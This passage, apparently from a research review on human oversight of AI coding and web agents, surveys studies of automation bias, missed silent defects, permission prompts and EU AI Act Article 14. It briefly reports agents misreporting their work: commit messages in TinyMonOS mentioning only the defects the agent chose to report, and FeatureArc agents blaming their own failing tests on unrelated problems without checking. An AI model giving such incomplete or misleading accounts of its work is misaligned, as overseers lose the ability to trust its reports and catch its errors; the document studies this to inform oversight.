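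Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. New users approve each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets the figures similarly, as oversight changing form instead of disappearing. Developers' own accounts offer some support for this, as 69% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary.

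The other reading is that experienced users have become less vigilant. In the same survey, 34% said they had grown less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approve requests by default. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy made up for it elsewhere. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review and did not use more safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These figures are self-reported, and people may not judge their own habits accurately.

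The rise in interruptions may not reflect greater vigilance. Users who approve every step can refuse a command at the prompt, but those who have turned the prompts off can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

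Both readings could be right, one about the agent's direction and the other about the safety of its commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reason developers gave for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. So people may watch whether the agent is doing what they want but pay little attention to whether each command is safe. That would also fit the many rejected plans and few refused prompts. This may be good enough for most work, because a user can correct a wrong approach several minutes later. But a command that deletes the only copy of a file can finish before anyone can interrupt it.

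### Which error the user makes

Anthropic's testers made errors of commission when they approved the planted commands, because the text of the prompt showed the danger. In the invoice example, a prompt that gives only the file name and the recipient contains nothing suspicious. Approving it is an error of commission only if the user could easily have opened the file or looked back at the earlier steps. Such an error is still one of commission even though the prompt left out information, because the user approved a specific action.

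With automatic approval, the user has no proposal to accept. If the agent deletes the wrong folder and a user who is supposed to be watching doesn't notice, that is an error of omission. It is also an error of omission when an automated check allows a dangerous command and the user assumes nothing is wrong because no warning appeared. Anthropic's check allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Replacing prompts with such a check removes most opportunities for errors of commission, but users have to notice the remaining dangerous commands without a prompt.

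## Accepting finished code from an agent

A user who gets permission prompts at least sees the steps that need approval. When an agent does the whole job, the user gets a finished program and has to decide what, if anything, to check. Some faults are obvious because the program crashes or fails a test. A silent defect triggers no warning and passes the checks provided, so the user has to look for it.

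In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people find such defects. Thirty-six Python programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent returned correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. The order varied between participants.

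Participants could submit a solution only after it passed automatic checks whose contents they could not see. According to the instructions, these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the task description and ask the agent questions. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had actually performed.

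Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants resolved 28, or 39%.

### A billing program that ignores refunds

In one task, the program had to calculate each member's total by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. If a member paid $40 and received a $40 refund, the program would give a total of $40 instead of zero.

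The totals are still correct for every member who has never had a refund. Rerunning the example in the task description, or even running a sensible test such as a cancelled charge, might not have revealed the problem. To find it, a participant had to test a refund or read the code that handled refunds. In the version of the task with a visible failure, the program returned an empty result, the checks failed, and a comment pointed out the problem.

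Participants resolved the refund defect more often than any other.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
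| Build a queue from waiting-list requests | Keeps a member's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The hardest defect was a single extra character, "<=" instead of "<", which made the program merge a class ending at ten with one starting at ten.

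Submitting any of these programs with its defect is an error of commission, because the participant passes on wrong code when the task description that contradicts it is one click away. But the passing checks worked much like an alarm that doesn't go off. One participant said that when the tests and the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test code and recorded actions to work out how far each of them got with each silent defect.

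| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks, but often they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without naming anything to look for. One participant asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. That can work, but if the agent has misunderstood refunds, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and the faulty code will pass.

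Another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't show whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, tested this, and found that the program failed. In 29 of the 43 unresolved cases, the participant never ran a test aimed at a specific risk like this. Most of these cases therefore went unresolved because participants didn't work out what to test. That is harder than the task in Skitka's simulator, where students knew which gauge to look at.

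In five cases, the wrong result was on the screen and the participant did not realise what it meant. This is similar to the mistake made by the medical students who opened the right page of the drug reference and still prescribed the dangerous drug. The catch rate was 45% if it includes the four defects that participants recognised but failed to fix.

An agent's account of its own work can also lead people to check the wrong thing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), employees of a large technology company asked a web-browsing agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them then got the right answer.

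In a second study, 12 people judged finished answers using different summaries of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a reasonable process and still get a wrong result, for example by visiting the right website and copying the wrong price.

The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In another test with 12 participants, people found errors faster with this display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. With so few participants, these results are preliminary, but they are a reason to test such displays for missed errors as well as speed.

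### Confidence and time

Dissanayake's participants left a silent defect unresolved in 43 cases, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code worked, because it was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. It averaged 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second.

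Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful. On the same five-point scale, thoroughness averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. People apparently had some sense of when they had checked less than usual, but were still confident in the result. However, they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough.

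Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the difference is a result of finding the defect, because the longer time includes repairing the code and testing it again. Five more minutes of checking would therefore not necessarily have found the remaining defects. Time alone was also not enough. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, where only one of 12 succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine did.

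*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people only had to judge code, so the time they took doesn't include repairs. In it, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an assertion written by an AI model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

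One function listed the elements that two lists had in common, without duplicates. Its incorrect assertion failed when the first list contained an element twice, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it realised that it was wrong. Of those who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised that it was correct.

These programmers had not delegated any work, and their only task was to judge correctness. They still missed half of the faulty assertions, so inattention is unlikely to explain all the defects that Dissanayake's participants missed. Some faults are hard to see even when someone is looking for them. Plain English explanations did not help overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

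### After a visible failure

Over the whole experiment, seeing an agent fail did not make participants check its later work more carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it.

Results in the later cases differed by timing. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, and that a single success may be enough to end this. Some participants described becoming suspicious after a failure.

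The evidence for this is weak, as the researchers caution. Only six people contributed the 11 cases with a correct task in between. The published counts are also inconsistent. The two groups resolved 12 defects and 1 defect, which makes 13 of 35, or 37%, but the published rate of 40% would require 14. If the missing case belongs to the group of 11, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

If extra care simply wore off, participants should have gone back to resolving about 39% of defects, the rate before any visible failure in that round, but they did far worse. Perhaps a success after a failure is especially reassuring, but the six people may also have been less careful or less skilled than the others. The difference between the two groups remained after adjusting for task difficulty, so difficulty probably doesn't account for all of it. With so few cases, the 50% rate is not clearly higher than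 39%.

The feedback between rounds may have had a larger effect. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did some additional checking in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but they tested a specific risk in 50% of tasks in the first round and 63% in the second. Such a test led them to recognise the defect in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second. One participant said that learning about a failed solution "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement.

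The first-round rate of 28% is therefore probably the better guide to how people behave when they have no reason to be suspicious. Even so, this agent returned faulty code in two tasks out of three, far more often than most people would tolerate at work. People using a better agent would have less reason to check. On the other hand, one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered.

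### Programming skill and experience with agents

Participants who rated their Python skills higher resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact figures could easily have been different, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with about two silent defects each. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident than the others.

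Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. That is plausible, because thinking of a test for refunds takes programming knowledge, which daily use of agents doesn't necessarily teach. Agent users also get little feedback on the defects they miss, like doctors whose prescribing system fails to flag a dangerous drug.

However, Kaufman and colleagues, with more than twice as many participants, found no sign that programming experience or Python expertise helped people judge assertions. Skill may matter more when people have to devise their own tests than when they judge a single line of logic. The pattern in the smaller experiment may also be partly due to chance.

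### Delegation compared with step-by-step help

None of Dissanayake's participants wrote the code without the agent, so the experiment cannot show how many defects resulted from delegating the work. A programmer working alone could also type "<=" instead of "<" or forget that a member may attend two classes. To isolate the effect of delegating, researchers would have to give similar people the same tasks with different kinds of help and count the remaining defects.

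*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) came closest to this. The study randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two AI tools for building a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. One tool was an agent that edited the students' files directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write the program themselves. Both tools used the same model.

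Students who used the agent finished faster, and their games met more of the requirements. On this task, delegating the work therefore led to fewer of the faults the researchers scored. But the students knew their own programs less well.

| Question about the student's own program | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in your code? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
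| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students with the agent did little better on the first question than the 50% expected from guessing, so they could barely recognise their own code. They did as well as the other students on the last question, which may be the closest of the three to the reasoning needed to find a defect. The experiment did not test whether they would overlook more defects.

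Next, all the students had to add features to their games using only the chatbot, and the two groups did about equally well. According to a statistical model of the results, students who had used the agent gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 because they understood it less. These estimates assume that comprehension caused the difference, which the experiment did not establish. Students who had used the agent knew they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent to the chatbot.

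*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more realistic tasks. Twenty students used both GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions while the programmer works, and OpenHands, an agent that writes and runs code by itself. The students used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent. They had 40 minutes to do one task with each tool, and both tasks were of the same type, such as fixing a bug in a large existing program. They completed 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Successful tasks took 25.1 minutes of the students' own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent.

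Students still failed to produce a correct solution in 40% of the tasks they did with the agent. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many of these students thought they had succeeded. A count of correct solutions does not distinguish students who ran out of time, and knew their work was unfinished, from those who handed in code without noticing a defect.

People who delegate a task to an agent can also check its work along the way. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete a ten-step task without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. In some trials they checked the work only at the end, and in others the agent also paused for checks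 at points chosen to minimize the expected total time.

The pauses cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. When the agent made its mistake early, the pauses shortened the task by about 29%, but when the mistake came late, they lengthened it by 4.5%. Each check was 38% quicker because people only had to consider the most recent steps. That might also make mistakes easier to find, but Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, not missed errors. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look for one.

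### Trust and the choice to delegate

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how much work people handed over. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) asked people to choose. Fifty-six participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, each answered seven questions about the order of events in short videos, then saw an answer attributed to an AI. After rating their trust in the system from 0 to 4, they chose what they would do with a similar task in future.

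Participants chose to use the AI but verify its output in 230 of the 392 trials (59%). They rejected its help in 114 (29%) and chose to delegate fully in 48 (12%). Trust was closely related to the choice, but even people who trusted the AI usually wanted to keep some control.

| Trust rating | Trials | Chose full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 175 | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 42% |

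The same people also delegated more when their trust was higher than usual for them. A one-point rise in trust was associated with about 15 times the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation, on a scale from rejecting to verifying to full delegation.

Participants also became more willing to delegate during the session, although their trust did not show the same trend. With each task, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22%, though this estimate is imprecise. Participants may have become comfortable with the AI or tired, but the study was not designed to separate these explanations.

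Some participants also saw an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions behind the AI's answer, which should have made the answer easier to check. They were more willing to delegate, but their choices did not match their trust any better than other participants' did. The groups were small and uneven, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

Chiatti and colleagues measured intentions, not behaviour. Choosing to verify took no effort and delegating saved no time, so people under pressure at work might delegate far more often than 12% of the time. An intention to verify also doesn't determine what a person will check. Dissanayake's participants verified the agent's work in some way in 65 of 71 tasks but left most of the silent defects in the code.

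## Why the two errors differ with the mode of use

Dissanayake's programmers checked something in almost every task but still missed most of the silent defects. Skitka's students could have avoided their errors of commission by glancing at a gauge. The two experiments used different people and tasks, so they can't prove that the mode of use caused the difference in errors. But the modes differ in how much people see, whether they have their own answer to compare with the AI's, and how hard it is to check.

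The table below takes one experiment from each of the eight cases.

| Case | What the person sees | Own answer? | What a check requires | Error the study could measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | Alerts, gauges and a map | Yes, if they watch the gauges | Looking at a known gauge | Both | Missed 41% of silent events (3% without the aid) and followed 65% of wrong directives |
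| Prescribing alerts | A patient's details and drug list, with warnings | Yes, for each drug | Connecting a reference page with the patient's history | Both | Prescribed 78% of dangerous drugs when the alert was missing (49% with alerts off) |
| Diagnostic suggestions | A suggested diagnosis during the consultation | Usually | Working through the case | Commission | Gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 57% of the time (40% when it was hidden) |
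| Film questions | An answer | Seldom | Remembering the film or searching for it | Commission, mixed with answers people had no evidence against | Gave wrong answers 88% of the time (41% without AI) |
| Judging AI answers | Candidate answers with reasons | Possibly, but the AI's answers are already on the screen | Judging the item independently | Mostly commission | Got 21% right when the model was wrong (37% without help) |
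| Drafted replies | A complete text | Seldom | Comparing the reply with the patient's message and record | Both, with no unaided group | Missed the errors in two thirds of faulty drafts |
| Permission prompts | One command | Seldom | Knowing what the command does and what came before it | Commission, with no unaided group | Approved 86% of dangerous commands |
| Finished code | A program that passes its checks | Seldom | Working out which requirement to test | Accepting a defect, with no unaided group | Left 61% of silent defects in the code |

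The results can't be used to rank the modes, because the researchers chose the faults and could have chosen easier or harder ones. Only the first five experiments also show how people did without the AI's output, so the evidence on how many errors AI adds is weakest for the modes in which AI does most of the work.

What a check requires changes more steadily down the table, from looking at a known gauge to working out what might be wrong.

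### Attention goes to what is on the screen

In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that attention is central to both errors. People can't attend to everything, and they give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling.

This can happen even when people do as much checking as before. Suppose a pharmacist has time to look up four of the 20 drugs on a list. If she chooses at random, she has a 20% chance of looking up any particular drug. If the software flags three drugs and she looks those up first, she has one look-up left for the other 17, so the chance for each of them falls to 6%. She still looks up four drugs, but she is much more likely to miss a dangerous drug that the software didn't flag. The medical students' look-ups also shifted towards the drugs with alerts.

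When something is missing, people have no alert to show them where to look, so whether they notice depends largely on whether they already have their own idea of what should be there.

Attention can't explain every error, because some people had the contradicting evidence on the screen and did not recognise it. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded programmers' eye movements with smart glasses. The rate and size of these movements did not reliably distinguish defects people resolved from those they missed. Pauses in typing were more informative, as participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they resolved a defect and 43% when they missed it. They may have used the pauses to read or think, although someone who has just found a defect also has more to think about. The analysis did not cover which lines of code people read, so it cannot show how many defects they looked at but did not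 notice.

### Out of the loop

People who hand a task to a machine can lose track of what it is doing and, over time, lose some of the skill they need to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating routine work leaves people to supervise the machine but gives them less of the experience they need to step in when it fails.

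Delegation makes mistakes harder to find because people no longer work out their own answer. A pathologist who has already estimated that a tissue sample contains 20% tumour cells will notice if the AI's estimate is 60%. But a programmer who never worked out how to total the charges has nothing to compare with the agent's version.

Even seeing an answer too early can weaken a person's own judgement. Shi and colleagues describe a question about how an AI had explained a trade. All three unaided raters correctly answered "no", with confidence of 50% to 75%. All three raters who saw candidate answers chose "yes", although their confidence was only 25% to 50%. The AI model's confidence was low enough that a system for dividing the work would have sent this question to a person. That person would have corrected the mistake if unaided, but repeated it after seeing the AI's suggestions. Shi and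 colleagues chose the example because the two groups disagreed completely, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Delegation also hides the AI's steps from the user. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that an AI agent wrote and built with an AI-written compiler. The full transcript contains 127 defects, but the agent's commit messages, the short notes that accompany saved changes, mention only the ones it chose to report. A person who follows the project through those notes may therefore get a misleading idea of where it went wrong.

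Earlier research on automation suggests that these losses matter. Human factors researchers use the term "lumberjack effect" for the finding that more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails, much as a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, citing a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The degree of automation (DOA) correlated at 0.51 with routine performance and at −0.34 with performance after people had to take over.

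The losses were greatest when the machine moved from helping people understand a situation to choosing what they should do. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. In mammography, the boundary falls roughly between a program that marks a suspicious area and one that recommends the next step. Skitka's aid told students which button to press, so it had already crossed the boundary.

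Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the lumberjack effect in 2019, using data from professional operators in a simulated nuclear power plant. More automation did not worsen the operators' performance, and it improved their scores on a measure of situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on). Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

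Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in that experiment never failed. The fault was in a valve, and the automation was there to help operators deal with such faults, so there was no reason to expect them to do worse with more help. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. Operators did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

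The point about the valve is convincing, but it only removes a counterexample. Wickens and colleagues are also defending their own theory. They acknowledge that the 18 experiments included few professionals doing complex work, and they leave open whether the effect occurs in such settings.

This research is also difficult to apply to AI because the measure of performance after a failure came from experiments in which the machine stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. An agent that returns a faulty program has not stopped, and the user gets no signal to take over. The experiments make it plausible that delegation leaves people less able to find faults, but they do not measure how many faults people miss. In the comparison of an agent with a chatbot, students who had used the agent barely recognised their own code, yet they could predict the effect of a change as well as the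 other students.

### When one acceptance can be both errors

In the flight simulator, errors of commission and omission happened on different events, so Skitka could count them separately. A person who accepts finished work from an AI makes only one decision, which can be both kinds of error at once.

Submitting the billing program that ignored refunds is an error of commission. But neither the agent nor the checks flagged the missing refund code, so the programmer also failed to notice it, which is an error of omission. A study that recorded both errors would count the same mistake twice.

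The AI's own faults are easier to separate. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies silent failures in agents' code repairs as omitted, inadequate or introduced. Two people independently classified a sample. They agreed on the category for 22 of the 24 cases that both considered genuine, and never disagreed about whether something had been omitted. So it still makes sense to ask whether the AI added something wrong or left something out, even when the person responds with a single click.

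To understand the person's error, it is more useful to ask what evidence they had when they accepted the work. In most cases where Dissanayake's participants left a silent defect in the code, they had never produced a result that could expose it. These cases count as errors of commission, but like many errors of omission, they happened because nothing drew the participants' attention to the problem. Warning these programmers to distrust the agent might not help, because they would still have to work out what to test. The two categories still help explain why someone accepted faulty work, but they no longer divide the mistakes into separate groups.

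A report that all tests passed can also cause both errors at once, because the user may wrongly believe it and conclude that nothing else needs checking.

### How uncaught errors add up

A long task gives the AI more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, and the person catches each mistake with probability d. The chance that a step contains an uncaught mistake is then e(1 − d). If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one uncaught mistake in n steps is:

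1 − (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step and a catch rate of 50%, each step has a 0.5% chance of an uncaught mistake. Over five steps, the chance of at least one is 2.5%, and over 50 steps it is 22%.

| Errors per step | Catch rate | Chance over 5 steps | Chance over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 2.5% | 22.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 22.2% |

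The second and fourth rows show the same risk because an AI that makes half as many mistakes is no safer here if its users stop checking. People also have to catch a larger share of its mistakes when they delegate longer tasks. By the formula, they would have to raise their catch rate from 50% to about 95% to keep the risk at 2.5% when a task grows from five steps to 50.

In practice, an agent's steps are not independent, because it often builds on its earlier mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on features they had to develop in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier mistake. It noticed the mistake in the other 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI systems have difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

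The agents missed mistakes that their own checks should have helped them catch. In 45% of the stages where those checks covered every stated requirement, the code still failed hidden tests, and 62% of these failures followed an earlier stage whose failure the agent had not noticed. Another 367 stages ended with one of the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or older problem, usually without checking whether the test had failed before its changes. A user who accepts that explanation ignores a visible warning of the defect.

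The formula can overstate or understate the risk, depending on what e measures. If e is the average share of steps that go wrong, including those spoiled by an earlier mistake, the formula overstates the chance of at least one uncaught mistake. For example, if uncaught mistakes always came in blocks of five, 50 steps would give only ten separate chances for a mistake. The chance of at least one would be about 5% instead of 22%, but every affected project would contain at least five mistakes. If e counts only new mistakes, the formula can give the right chance of at least one, but it doesn't measure how many later steps each mistake spoils.

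The catch rate also varies between users. Suppose half of users catch every mistake and the other half catch none. Their average catch rate is 50%, but over 50 steps the careful users have no uncaught mistakes and the others have a 39.5% chance of at least one. The average risk is about 20%, close to the formula's 22%, but neither group's risk is near that average. A user's catch rate can also fall during a long session, as may have happened with the testers who approved dangerous commands.

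Mistakes can also hide one another. In *TinyMonOS*, a multiplication instruction ignored one of its numbers, so the program calculated wrong positions in lists of data. The code that stored the data and the code that read it used the same wrong position, so the program still found each value. Checking the results of either piece of code would not have revealed the mistake. Such defects appear only when the data reaches code that the agent did not write, or when someone compares the data with an independently calculated value.

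Finally, the formula assumes that the person checks every step, whereas someone who delegates a whole task may check only the result. With a 1% error rate per step, a 50-step task has a 39.5% chance of containing at least one mistake. If people checked only at the end and fully corrected 39% of the faulty results, about 24% of all results would still be faulty. The 39% comes from Dissanayake's short tasks, which had one defect each, so people would probably do worse on a long task with several defects.

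### When less checking is right

If AI makes fewer mistakes, people can be right to check less. They would waste time if they checked a calculator's every sum. A check prevents a loss only when the AI has made a mistake and the person catches it, so it pays when:

e × d × loss > cost of the check

Suppose an AI system enters invoices into a company's accounts and gets 1% of them wrong. Having a bookkeeper check an invoice costs $2 of her time, and she catches half of the mistakes. If an uncaught mistake costs $300 to fix, each check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $300 = $1.50, which is less than the check costs. For large invoices, where a mistake would cost $5,000, each check saves an average of $25 and is worth doing.

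If a better system made only one mistake in 10,000 invoices, checking the large ones would save an average of 25 cents each, so the bookkeeper should stop checking them. Rare mistakes can still justify a check if they are serious enough. If an agent had a one in 100,000 chance of deleting records worth $1 million, and a $2 check would catch the mistake half the time, the check would save an average of $5.

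This rule supports part of the case for relying on a mostly correct aid, but it doesn't justify every failure to check. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular AI users, people reported checking less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had done well before. These are sensible considerations, but some people realised only after a visible mistake that they had stopped checking properly, so they can hardly have decided beforehand that the risk was worth taking.

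People rely less on an AI when they see it make more mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. They bid an average of 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

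Their bids changed less than the tool's record justified. If it kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. People therefore undervalued the tool, especially when it was most accurate. This may have been reasonable, because they had to write their own instructions and could not be sure of writing them as well as the person in the demonstration. The experiment also made every failure obvious, whereas users of a real system may never find out about defects that show no visible sign.

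The bookkeeper has the same difficulty, but she can still use the mistakes she catches to decide whether her present check is worth its cost. If she catches a mistake in one of every 200 invoices, e × d is 0.5%, which is all she needs to know for that decision. But she can't tell whether the system makes mistakes in 1% of invoices and she catches half of them, or it makes mistakes in 5% and she catches a tenth. If each mistake costs $5,000, the uncaught ones would cost an average of $25 per invoice in the first case and $225 in the second, so a more thorough check would be worth much more in the second. To find out which is true, she would have to compare a random sample with the original invoices much more carefully than usual.

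The person who saves time by not checking may also be different from the person who bears the loss. A doctor who skips a check saves a minute, but the patient suffers if the AI is wrong. The rule gives the right answer only if the doctor counts the patient's loss as well as her own.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" that they may automatically rely or over-rely on the output. This applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

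This wording fits errors of commission better than errors of omission, because it refers to relying on an output. Another part of Article 14 covers some errors of omission by requiring that overseers be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies. But a system can miss a problem without behaving unusually, so an overseer who watches only for anomalies could miss it too.

Making people aware of the bias may also achieve little. In the earlier experiments, people trained about the bias still made many errors of commission, and the training had no clear effect on errors of omission. Article 14 requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools" for effective oversight, which could include screens that make evidence easier to check. It does not require providers to show that overseers catch a certain share of mistakes.

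Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that its legislative history does not explain why. They also argue that the causes of the bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. For example, a provider can design a clearer screen for its system, but the hospital using it decides how many cases a doctor must review in an hour.

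Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Skitka's pairs did not clearly outperform people working alone, but the partners worked together, and one member of each pair also had arithmetic to do. Two people who each compare the images without knowing the other's answer might do better.

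None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that the 2026 amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Coding agents and writing assistants are not high-risk simply because people rely on them, so Article 14 will not cover most of their everyday use.
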